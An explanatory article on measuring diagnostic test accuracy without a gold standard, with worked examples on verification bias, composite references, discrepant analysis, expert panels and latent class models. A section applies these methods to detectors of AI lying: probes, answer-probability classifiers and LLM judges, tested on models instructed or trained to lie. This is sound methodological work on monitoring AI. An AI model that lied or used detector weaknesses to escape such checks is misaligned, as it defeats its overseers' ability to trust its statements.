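# Evaluating diagnostic tests without a gold standard, and what the methods assume about AI truth detectors

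## What does it take to measure a test's accuracy, and when is there no gold standard?

A diagnostic test indicates whether someone has a particular condition. All tests make some mistakes, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how many and of which kind. Researchers usually measure this with a diagnostic accuracy study, in which they give the test to a group of people, use a better method to establish who has the condition, and count how often the test was right. But the better method may be too dangerous to use on everybody, may make mistakes itself, or may not exist. Medicine and psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement) have ways to judge a test in these cases, all of which rely on assumptions to make up for not knowing who has the condition. AI researchers now face the same problem, because they are building tools to tell whether a language model is lying and have few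 confirmed lies to try them on.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and exactly half of them have the condition. The figures here are invented.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Test negative | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test calls positive, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it calls negative, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The test calls the other 50 non-cases positive, so the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, is 10%. Prevalence is the share of true cases in the group tested, here 50%.

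To fill in the columns, someone has to decide who has the condition. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting accuracy studies, calls the best available way to do this the reference standard. A reference standard may make errors. One that makes none is a gold standard, and only a gold standard guarantees that the 400 people in the top left cell all have the condition. Doctors often use "gold standard" more loosely. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of malaria, where expert microscopy is the gold standard for newer tests, although usually nobody knows how accurate the individual microscopist is.

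Bossuyt and colleagues treat it as well established that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and the tests they have already had. A study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers will tend to overstate a test's accuracy, because advanced disease is easier to detect and the volunteers lack the other illnesses that might cause false positives.

### What a positive result means

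A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that they have the condition. In the table, 400 of the 450 people who tested positive have it, so the positive predictive value is 89%.

If 1,000 people take the same test and only 10 have the condition, the prevalence is 1%. With 80% sensitivity, the test finds 8 of the 10. With 90% specificity, it also flags 99 of the 990 people without the condition. Only 8 of the 107 positives are real, so the positive predictive value drops to 7.5%. It drops because many more of the people tested don't have the condition, not because the test has become worse. The negative predictive value, the share of people with negative results who don't have the condition, rises from 82% (450 of 550) to 99.8% (891 of 893).

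With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence, the general formula is:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reminded laboratories of this during the COVID-19 pandemic. *COVID antigen tests carry false positive risk* (Oakes, 2020) reports the agency's example of a test with 98% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 80% at 10% prevalence but only 30% at 1% prevalence, where 70 of every 100 positive results are false. (A sensitivity of about 80% roughly reproduces both figures.) Without a gold standard, the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence in the formula may all be unknown.

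### Three kinds of missing truth

Sometimes the truth can be established, but not easily. A pathologist can tell whether tissue is cancerous by examining it, but taking the tissue is invasive, and Lim and colleagues note that doctors do it only when they already strongly suspect a tumour. Counting only the patients who had biopsies distorts the table. Suppose that in the first example everyone with a positive test has a biopsy, but only one in ten of those with a negative test does. The biopsies then cover 400 true positives, 50 false positives, 10 false negatives and 45 true negatives. Sensitivity appears to be 98% (400 of 410) instead of 80%, and specificity appears to be 47% (45 of 95) instead of 90%.

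This is called verification bias, and it can often be corrected. If doctors chose the negatives for biopsy at random, counting each of them ten times recovers the original table. If they chose patients who worried them for some other reason, this simple reweighting fails and the statistician has to model how they chose. In the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) counted 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some participants get the gold standard.

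Latent tuberculosis infection is a harder case because no available test can establish for certain whether a person has it. *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of TST and IGRAs* (Sriram, Abualfaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the presence of tuberculosis bacteria in the lungs of a person with no symptoms and no sign of active disease. The skin test and the newer blood test (the interferon-gamma release assay, or IGRA) both detect the immune system's reaction to proteins from the bacterium. A skin reaction can also come from a vaccination, or from an infection that the body has since cleared. Waiting to see who falls ill doesn't help much, because the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that only 5–10% of infected people ever develop the disease. WHO also estimates that about a quarter of the world's population is infected, but adds that nobody knows the figure with certainty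 because there is no gold standard.

Without a gold standard, researchers use proxies, and the measured accuracy depends heavily on the proxy. Sriram and colleagues pooled 39 studies. The blood test's sensitivity was 31% when studies counted anyone who had been in contact with a tuberculosis patient as infected, and 59% when they counted people with a history of tuberculosis. The studies tested different patients, which may explain part of the gap. But many contacts of a tuberculosis patient never catch the infection, and when the test correctly calls them negative, the result is counted as a missed infection and lowers the measured sensitivity.

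With depression, it is less clear that there is a hidden fact at all. Doctors diagnose it by asking questions and watching how the patient behaves, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives it as an example of a condition for which no single test yields a perfect diagnosis. Under the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), the American handbook of psychiatric disorders, anyone who has enough of the listed symptoms for long enough meets the definition of major depression. But clinicians apply the list inconsistently. In the field trials for the manual's fifth edition, repeat assessments of the same patients agreed with a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Post-traumatic stress disorder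 reached 0.67. Florian Seemüller, writing in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, found the result for depression very disappointing.

A higher kappa would show that clinicians agree, but they could still be wrong. For depression, it is hard to say what being right would mean beyond applying the list correctly. Psychologists call a property like this a construct, meaning something that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

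These differences determine how far researchers can check the assumptions that replace a gold standard. With tumours, they can biopsy a sample of patients and see whether an assumption held. With latent tuberculosis, an assumption is either correct or not, but nobody can observe which. With depression, a statistical model may sort patients clearly into two groups by their answers, but someone still has to argue that one of the groups is the people with depression. The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. WHO defines tuberculosis infection as a persistent immune response to the bacterium's proteins without signs of disease, and under that definition the immune response is the condition itself rather than evidence of it.

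### Truth detectors for AI models

A truth detector is any method that outputs a verdict on whether an AI model's statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether it is a lie. These verdicts can differ, since a model can sincerely believe something false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. The detector's input is usually a transcript. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for instance, the detector receives a user's question and the model's reply, but not the separate instructions that told the model to be truthful or to deceive. The detector then produces a score, which a threshold converts into a yes or a no.

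Cooney and colleagues compared the main kinds:

- An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. One version averages its score over the whole reply. Another puts a follow-up question to the model ("did you lie in the last message?") and takes the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no.
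- A classifier on answer probabilities needs no access to the model's insides. After the suspect reply, the tester asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each. The classifier works from those 50 numbers.
- A judge is a second language model that reads the exchange together with the chain of thought, the reasoning that the first model writes out before it answers. It grades its confidence that the first model lied from 0 to 10, and Cooney and colleagues counted 8 or more as a lie.

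Predictive values matter for AI truth detectors as they do in medicine. When Cooney and colleagues re-ran a published activation probe and corrected a discrepancy in how its threshold was set, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies at a 1% false-positive rate. If those rates carried over to a setting where one reply in a hundred is a lie, about 43% of the flagged replies would be lies. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, the figure would be about 7%.

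To measure such rates, researchers need correctly labelled replies, but verified examples of a model knowingly lying are scarce. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this is because a label depends on what the model believes and intends. Researchers make do with models that they have instructed to lie, or with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour such as lying about a secret. With some effort, a person can often look up whether a reply is true, much as a pathologist can examine tissue. But Smith and colleagues think that establishing a model's beliefs and goals is difficult at best, and that at worst there may be no determinate answer. In the first case, belief would be more like latent tuberculosis, and in the second, more like depression.

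### Conditional independence

Many methods for doing without a gold standard compare several imperfect tests with one another. The simplest of these assume conditional independence, which means that among people with the same true status, one test's result does not help predict another's.

Suppose a house has two smoke alarms. Both go off when there is a fire, so their signals match more often than chance would produce. This doesn't violate the independence assumption, because the fire explains the match and the assumption applies separately to days with a fire and days without one. Say each alarm goes off falsely on 10 of every 100 days without a fire. If one hangs over the toaster and the other outside the shower, burnt toast sets off the first and steam sets off the second, so both sound together on about 1 day in 100 (10% of 10%). If both hang over the toaster, they sound together on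 nearly all of the 10 days. Anyone who hears both will then feel surer that the house is on fire, even though the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

In symbols, for two tests A and B and true status D, the assumption is:

P(A and B both positive | D) = P(A positive | D) × P(B positive | D)

This has to hold both for people with the condition and for people without it. When it doesn't, the tests have conditional dependence, meaning they share errors and tend to go wrong on the same people. Lim and colleagues give the example of bacterial culture and PCR, a technique that detects an organism's genetic material. Both need the organism to be in the sample, so both are likely to miss a patient whose sample happens to contain very little of it. Lim and colleagues recommend combining tests that work in biologically different ways, such as one that detects the organism's proteins, one that detects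 the patient's antibodies, and a scan.

Three families of methods are used when there is no gold standard. A latent class model treats the true status as an unobserved category and infers it from the pattern of test results, estimating each test's accuracy and the prevalence together. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard*, a review of 64 studies, found that use of these models had risen sharply within a decade, notably in infectious disease. Some versions assume conditional independence, and others, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain, try to model the dependence. The Dawid–Skene model applies the same idea to raters, such as several doctors judging the same patients, and estimates a separate table of error rates for each rater. Construct validation, which comes from psychology, means checking whether a test's scores behave as they should if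 the test measures what its makers intend. For example, scores on a depression questionnaire should fall when a patient recovers, and should track other measures of depression more closely than measures of something else.

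## What goes wrong when an imperfect reference is treated as the truth?

When there is no gold standard, researchers often take the best reference standard they have and fill in the two-by-two table as if the reference made no errors. Its errors can then make a good test look bad or a mediocre one look perfect, depending on whether the two tests are wrong about the same people.

### A perfect test and a copy

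Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are ill, and that the reference standard has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It finds 160 of the 200 ill people and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 healthy ones. That makes 200 positives, of whom 160 are ill, and 800 negatives, of whom 760 are healthy.

A perfect new test scored against this reference would appear to have a sensitivity of 80%, because it is positive for 160 of the 200 people the reference classifies as ill. Its specificity would appear to be 95%, because it is negative for 760 of the 800 people the reference classifies as healthy. The new test's 40 apparent false positives are ill people whom the reference missed, and its 40 apparent false negatives are healthy people whom the reference wrongly classified as ill.

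The perfect test's apparent sensitivity and specificity are the reference's positive and negative predictive values, which change with prevalence. They match the reference's own sensitivity and specificity here only because the reference flags exactly as many people as are ill. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were ill, the reference would flag 16 of them and 49 healthy people, and the perfect test's sensitivity would appear to be 25% (16 of 65).

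A test that always agrees with the reference appears to be perfect, even though its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 95%. The table also includes a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, first with errors unrelated to the reference's and then with errors that overlap the reference's as much as possible.

| New test | True sensitivity / specificity | Apparent sensitivity / specificity |
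|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 80% / 95% |
| Good, independent errors | 90% / 90% | 74% / 86% |
| Good, shared errors | 90% / 90% | 100% / 92.5% |
| Copy of the reference | 80% / 95% | 100% / 100% |

The direction of the bias depends on whether the test and the reference share errors. If they err independently, an imperfect reference makes a useful test look worse than it is, or at best leaves its score unchanged. Shared errors raise the score and may raise it above its true value. Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which has happened.

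### Where the bias comes from

Write Se and Sp for the new test's true sensitivity and specificity, Se_R and Sp_R for the reference's, and p for prevalence. Under conditional independence:

Apparent Se = [p × Se × Se_R + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − Sp_R)] / [p × Se_R + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_R)]

The denominator is the share of people who test positive on the reference. The numerator is the share who test positive on both tests, including some who are not ill. For the good test with independent errors, the numerator is 0.144 + 0.004 and the denominator is 0.2, which gives 74%.

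If the reference never gives a false positive, Sp_R is 1 and the apparent sensitivity equals the true sensitivity, however many cases the reference misses. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the matching result that the apparent specificity equals the true specificity if the reference never misses a case. They also show that shared errors add a term to the apparent sensitivity. This term is the extra share of people whom both tests call positive, beyond what independence predicts, divided by the share whom the reference calls positive.

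One real example is melioidosis, a bacterial infection that laboratories diagnose by culture. Culture almost never gives a false positive but misses many patients. Lim and colleagues re-analysed 320 suspected cases from northeast Thailand. An antibody test (an ELISA) had a specificity of only 73% against culture, and researchers had discarded it. A latent class model estimated culture's sensitivity at about 62% and the antibody test's specificity at about 95%. The antibody test's sensitivity stayed at about 82%, as the formula predicts for a reference without false positives. The 95% depends on the model's assumptions, but a sensitive test could easily look unspecific against a reference that misses more than a third of the patients.

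*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of an automated DNA test called Xpert, reports a similar gap. The test's specificity was about 62% against culture alone and close to 100% against composite or clinical diagnoses.

### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the reference errs, they can work backwards from a study's results to the new test's accuracy. In the example of the good test with independent errors, 148 people test positive on both tests, 112 only on the new test and 52 only on the reference, and 688 test negative on both.

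The reference flags 80% of ill people and 5% of healthy ones, and it flagged 200 people in all. Only one number of ill people fits, which is 200 (160 + 40). The same reasoning works among the 260 people who tested positive on the new test. The reference flagged 148 of them, which fits only if 180 are ill and 80 are healthy (144 + 4). The new test therefore found 180 of 200 ill people and wrongly flagged 80 of 800 healthy ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. For sensitivity, the whole calculation reduces to:

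Corrected Se = [both positive − (1 − Sp_R) × new test positive] / [reference positive − (1 − Sp_R) × everyone]

With these numbers it is (148 − 13) / (200 − 50), or 90%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates assumed for the reference are accurate. If the reference's specificity is really 95% but the researchers believe it is 93%, the new test's corrected sensitivity comes out at 99.8%. If they believe it is 98%, they get 79%. If they believe it is 90%, they get 122%, which is impossible, so they can at least tell that something is wrong. A mistake about the reference's sensitivity doesn't affect the new test's corrected sensitivity, but it does affect its corrected specificity. If they believe the reference's sensitivity is 90% when it is really 80%, the corrected specificity falls from 90% to 88%.

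The correction also assumes conditional independence. Suppose the new test wrongly flags 16 instead of 4 of the 40 healthy people whom the reference wrongly flags, while its overall accuracy stays the same. Its apparent sensitivity is then 80%, and the correction raises it to 98%, although the true sensitivity is 90%.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven correction methods of this kind. One of them gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single estimate, which is more honest about the uncertainty. Their review covers 209 articles and sorts the methods into four groups, mostly by what the researchers have to work with:

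| Situation | Methods |
|---|---|
| A gold standard that only some participants received | Corrections for verification bias, and methods for studies that gave the other participants a different reference |
| One imperfect reference with known error rates | The correction methods just described |
| Several imperfect tests, with no reliable error rates | Composite reference standards, discrepant analysis, expert panels and latent class models |
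| Other designs | Studies of how far tests agree, comparisons of how often they are positive, and validation studies, which check whether a test does what its makers designed it to do |

The reviewers consider agreement and positivity rates exploratory and say they cannot establish accuracy by themselves. Researchers also often lack reliable error rates for a reference, so they use several imperfect tests.

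### Composite reference standards

A composite reference standard combines several tests by a rule fixed in advance. Under an "or" rule, a person counts as ill if any test is positive, and under an "and" rule, only if all are.

If two references each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity and err independently, counting a person as ill when either is positive (the "or" rule) finds 96% of ill people but lowers specificity to 90%. Requiring both to be positive (the "and" rule) raises specificity to 99.75% but finds only 64% of ill people. With 200 ill people in 1,000, a perfect new test would appear to have 71% sensitivity and 99% specificity against the "or" composite, and 98% sensitivity and 92% specificity against the "and" composite. Against either reference alone, it would appear to have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so each rule makes one of the two estimates more accurate and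 the other less accurate.

Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show that adding more tests to an "or" rule keeps raising the composite's sensitivity, and keeps lowering its specificity unless every component has perfect specificity.

Blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid fever, gives no false positives but finds only about half of the cases. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) constructed an example in which a patient counts as having typhoid if they have a fever and are positive on either blood culture or a second test with 85% sensitivity and specificity. This composite finds 74% of cases and has a specificity of 88%. They assumed a prevalence of 20% and a new test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If all the errors are independent,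 the formula gives the new test an apparent sensitivity of 80% against culture alone, which is correct, but only 52% against the composite, even though the composite finds more cases than culture does. The new test's apparent specificity improves slightly, from 82% against culture to 85% against the composite.

The choice of rule can also determine the result. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* (MacLean, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) revisits a study of tuberculosis outside the lungs at a hospital in New Delhi. For tuberculous meningitis, the original researchers had used four composites, which required at least one, two, three or four positive tests. Xpert's sensitivity was 33%, 50%, 70% or 100%, depending on the composite. The 100% was guaranteed because Xpert was one of the four tests, so nobody could meet the strictest rule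 without a positive Xpert result. Using a latent class model, MacLean and colleagues estimated the sensitivity at 53%, with a wide interval of 36% to 73%.

Including the new test in its own reference is called incorporation, and researchers sometimes do it deliberately. *Accuracy of Xpert Ultra in Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis among Children*, a study in Uganda, counted a child as having tuberculosis if any of Xpert, culture or Ultra (a newer version of Xpert) was positive. The researchers argued that a false positive from a specific DNA test was unlikely in children whom doctors were already treating for the disease. They may be right, but the study could not check this, because its rule counted every positive Ultra result as correct. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe composites as leaving out the test under evaluation, which avoids this problem. The new test may still share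 errors with a component that uses the same kind of sample or detects the same substance.

Composites are simple and open to inspection. In the typhoid literature, Storey and colleagues found 60 comparisons that used composites, but the rules varied from study to study. They want all researchers to adopt the same rule so that results become comparable. Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, object that a shared rule would not be enough, because estimates based on a composite change with prevalence. Even under the same rule, two hospitals with different proportions of typhoid patients could report different accuracies for the same test.

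### Discrepant analysis

In discrepant analysis, researchers first compare the new test with an imperfect reference. They accept the results on which the two agree and use another test, the resolver, to settle who is ill in the remaining cases. They then recalculate the new test's accuracy. This saves money and seems sensible, since the extra effort goes to the doubtful cases.

The new test's results help determine who is retested. If the resolver agrees with the new test, an apparent error is reclassified as a correct result; otherwise it remains an error. Nobody retests the people on whom the new test and the reference agree, so errors that both made still count as correct results. The new test's apparent sensitivity and specificity can therefore only rise or stay the same.

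Settling disagreements this way makes even a coin toss look more accurate. If we toss a coin for each of the 1,000 people in the first example and count heads as a positive result, its sensitivity and specificity against the reference are both 50%, which is correct. If a resolver that makes no errors then settles every disagreement, the coin's measured sensitivity rises to 60% and its specificity to 52.5%. The copy of the reference does better still. It never disagrees with the reference, so none of its results are retested and it keeps its perfect score.

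In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, a new DNA test's sensitivity rose from 93.6% to 94.5% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% after researchers resolved its disagreements with the reference. Some of the increase may reflect real errors in the reference, but the procedure could not have lowered either figure.

A higher score can be more accurate, because the first comparison may have greatly underestimated the test. Subtil and colleagues worked through a case with 10% prevalence, a new test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and two references that each had 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When all the errors are independent, their formulas give the new test a sensitivity of 56% against a single reference, 85% against an "and" composite and 94% after discrepant analysis. Discrepant analysis came closest to the true 90%,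 but its advantage depends on the setting, and the overestimate grows when the new test and the first reference share errors.

Most statisticians who have studied discrepant analysis advise against it. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward. According to Subtil and colleagues, the FDA considers the method inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a modified version in which researchers also retest a sample of the people on whom the tests agreed. This can reveal errors the tests share, but the reviewers think the modified version still needs study.

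Researchers can also investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports further DNA tests on the disputed samples but calculates accuracy from the original comparison. It labels the results "sensitivity or positive percent agreement", and likewise pairs specificity with negative percent agreement. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the agreement terms when the reference is imperfect, because "sensitivity" suggests a comparison with the truth.

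### Expert panels

An expert panel reviews everything known about each patient and decides who has the condition. Unlike a fixed rule, it can weigh a test result differently for a patient with an unusual history and consider what happened to the patient later. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used panels. Thirty of those studies were on psychiatric conditions, half of them on dementia.

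The flexibility makes a panel's verdicts hard to reproduce. Among the studies that gave the panel's size, nearly half used only two members. Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of the 81 studies left out key information about how the panel worked, and only 17 reported a measure of agreement, either between members or between the panel's repeat judgments of the same patients. Even agreement would not rule out shared errors, because the members usually read the same summary of the same test results.

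A more specific error is to let the panel see the result of the test under evaluation, because experts may well defer to an impressive new scan. Suppose that a panel would normally reach the same verdicts as the reference in the first example, but that it sees the coin's results, believes they come from a serious test, and changes its verdict to match the coin in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The coin then appears to have a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 69%.

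Of the 53 studies in the review that reported what the panel could see, 23 withheld the result of the test being evaluated and 21 showed the panel everything. The same problem can favour an older test over a newer one. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for infection in newborns, and found that in 10 of 18 studies the reference standard included the older marker that procalcitonin was being compared with. Any resulting bias would make the older marker look more accurate than it is.

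If the new test is good, withholding its result deprives the panel of useful evidence and leads to more misclassified patients. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding, in which the panel makes a diagnosis without the new test, then sees the result and decides again. Comparing the two diagnoses shows how much the test influenced the panel, but not whether the change was right. Only two of the 81 studies used this method. The planners of *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a large trial of two kinds of bowel scan, considered staged approaches but judged them impractical because of the time and staff they would need.

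Panels also tend to give a firm answer even when they are in doubt. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, argue that forcing a panel to say yes or no about every patient can itself bias the new test's measured accuracy, because the analysis treats a near guess the same as a clear diagnosis. Bertens and colleagues suggest recording how certain the panel is about each patient, so researchers can give doubtful diagnoses less weight.

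## How can agreement among three tests reveal how accurate each one is?

Researchers use composite references and expert panels to decide who is ill. With a latent class model, they can skip that step and use only the results of several imperfect tests on the same people. If the model's assumptions hold, three tests are enough to estimate the prevalence of the illness and the accuracy of each test, and the arithmetic is simple enough for a pocket calculator.

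### The two-class model

The simplest latent class model assumes that every patient is either ill or healthy, that each test has a single sensitivity and a single false-positive rate, and that the tests err independently within each class (conditional independence). The table shows 10,000 invented patients who took three tests. The last column gives the number of ill patients in each row, which the researchers would not know.

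| Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Patients | Ill (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 1,024 | 1,008 |
| + | + | − | 576 | 432 |
| + | − | + | 316 | 252 |
| + | − | − | 684 | 108 |
| − | + | + | 256 | 112 |
| − | + | − | 1,344 | 48 |
| − | − | + | 604 | 28 |
| − | − | − | 5,196 | 12 |

Write ρ for the prevalence, and Se1 and F1 for the sensitivity and false-positive rate of test 1, with matching symbols for the other tests. Every row mixes ill and healthy people. The share of patients in the second row, for instance, is:

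P(+ + −) = ρ × Se1 × Se2 × (1 − Se3) + (1 − ρ) × F1 × F2 × (1 − F3)

The other rows have formulas of the same kind. Together they contain seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false-positive rates. The table has eight rows, but they must add up to 10,000, so only seven of the frequencies are free to vary. That gives seven equations for seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, made the same count for other numbers of tests:

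| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Free frequencies | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

Two tests are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Using only tests 1 and 2, the researchers would find 1,600 patients positive on both, 1,000 positive on test 1 alone, 1,600 positive on test 2 alone and 5,800 positive on neither. The true prevalence is 20%, with sensitivities of 90% and 80% and false-positive rates of 10% and 20%. But a prevalence of 50%, with sensitivities of 51% and 63% and false-positive rates of about 1%, would produce the same four counts. Testing more patients would not help distinguish between these two explanations.

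### Solving for three tests

Pepe and Janes (2005) derived formulas for the three-test case in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* because they thought the usual computer fitting kept people from seeing where the estimates came from. They started from how often the tests agree.

Test 1 is positive for 26% of the patients, test 2 for 32% and test 3 for 22%. Call these shares p1, p2 and p3. If tests 1 and 2 were unrelated, both would be positive for 26% × 32%, or 8.32%, of the patients. In fact both are positive for 16%. The excess is the covariance of the two tests, written c12:

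c12 = p12 − p1 × p2 = 0.16 − 0.0832 = 0.0768

Here p12 is the share positive on both. In the same way, c13 is 0.0768 and c23 is 0.0576.

Under the model, this excess arises only because both tests respond to the illness. Let d1 be the sensitivity of test 1 minus its false-positive rate, which measures how well the test separates ill from healthy people. An ill person's chance of a positive result on test 1 is above the average for all patients by (1 − ρ) × d1, and a healthy person's chance is below it by ρ × d1. Conditional independence allows us to multiply the deviations for two tests within each class. Averaging over the two classes then gives:

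c12 = ρ(1 − ρ)² × d1 × d2 + (1 − ρ)ρ² × d1 × d2 = ρ(1 − ρ) × d1 × d2

The three covariances give three equations, but there are four unknowns in them (ρ, d1, d2 and d3). The fourth equation comes from all three tests together. Score each result as 1 or 0, subtract the test's average, multiply the three differences for each patient, and take the mean over all patients. This is the third central moment, t. It can be calculated from the observed shares, and the model gives a second expression for it:

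t = p123 − p12 × p3 − p13 × p2 − p23 × p1 + 2 × p1 × p2 × p3 = 0.027648

t = ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ) × d1 × d2 × d3

Dividing t by the square root of the product of the covariances cancels d1, d2 and d3 and leaves only the prevalence:

V = t / √(c12 × c13 × c23) = (1 − 2ρ) / √(ρ(1 − ρ))

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

ρ(1 − ρ) = 1 / (4 + V²), and so ρ = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²))

For the 10,000 patients V is 1.5, so ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.16 and the prevalence is either 20% or 80%. (The working paper misprints the minus sign under the root as a plus, which would give prevalences of 114% and −14%.)

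Taking 20% for now, the accuracy of each test follows. For test 1:

d1² = c12 × c13 / (c23 × ρ(1 − ρ)) = 0.64, so d1 = 0.8

Se1 = p1 + (1 − ρ) × d1 = 0.26 + 0.64 = 0.90

F1 = p1 − ρ × d1 = 0.26 − 0.16 = 0.10

The same steps give test 2 a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and test 3 a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. These are the values used to invent the patients.

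The formula gives a large d1 when test 1 agrees strongly with the other two tests, relative to how strongly those two agree with each other. If tests 1 and 2 are good and test 3 is poor, c12 is large while c13 and c23 are small, so d1 and d2 are large and d3 is small.

Pepe and Janes had no intuitive explanation for the prevalence formula, which they found intriguing because it doesn't directly include the share of positive results on each test. One explanation is that V equals the skewness of the hidden status. When few people are ill, a small group lies far above the average and a large group slightly below it, so V is positive. At 50% prevalence, the groups balance and V is zero. The tests' error rates shrink t and the covariances in proportion, so the error rates cancel out of V.

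Researchers can also use the estimates to calculate how likely each patient is to be ill. Of the 256 patients who are positive on tests 2 and 3 but negative on test 1, the model puts 112, or 44%, in the ill class. A majority vote would classify all 256 as ill. The model gives more weight to the negative result because test 1 is the most accurate of the three.

### The mirror solution

The other root, a prevalence of 80%, fits the table equally well. In that solution, 8,000 patients are ill, test 1 has a sensitivity of 10% and a false-positive rate of 90%, and the other two tests are also positive more often in healthy patients than in ill ones. This is the first solution with the labels "ill" and "healthy" exchanged, which statisticians call label swapping. No amount of data can rule it out, because the data don't show which class is the ill one.

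Researchers exclude the mirror solution by assuming that the tests are better than chance, meaning that ill people are more likely than healthy people to test positive. They need to assume this about only one informative test, because the covariances between tests then show whether the others are better or worse than chance. Two tests with a positive covariance are either both better or both worse, while a negative covariance means that one is better and the other is worse. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption for a laboratory test with a known mechanism. It is easier to dispute for a construct such as depression, where it is less clear what the tests respond to.

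### Three readers of chest X-rays

Walter and Irwig applied the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently judged whether each X-ray showed thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The formulas above give the same results as the published estimates, including a prevalence of 5.4%.

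| Reader | Sensitivity (latent class) | Sensitivity (majority verdict as truth) | False-positive rate (latent class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 86% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 64% | 75% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% | 1.0% |

Taking the majority verdict as the truth makes all three readers look more sensitive. A man whose pleural thickening only one reader noticed is classed as healthy, so missing it doesn't lower the other two readers' measured sensitivity.

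The latent class estimates of sensitivity are imprecise because only about 90 of the men belong to the ill class. The standard error for reader 2's sensitivity is 17 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 31% to 98%. The false-positive rates, which are estimated from about 1,600 healthy men, have standard errors of half a percentage point or less.

Reader 2 agrees least with the others, so the model estimates that he is the least accurate. Walter and Irwig point out that he may have been using a different diagnostic strategy, and that readers 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes. With only three tests, the data can't settle this, because estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven free frequencies and leaves none for checking whether errors are independent. Pepe and Janes therefore cautioned strongly against using the method with only three tests. In the published version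 of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how each test works.

### Two tests in two populations

Often only two tests exist. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two can be enough if researchers use them in two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three free frequencies, for a total of six. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two false-positive rates and two prevalences.

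Suppose the 10,000 patients above are population A, and tests 1 and 2 are also given to population B, where half the people are ill.

| Group | Test 1 positive | Test 2 positive | Both positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone healthy (calculated) | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Population A | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Population B | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Everyone ill (calculated) | 90% | 80% | 72% |

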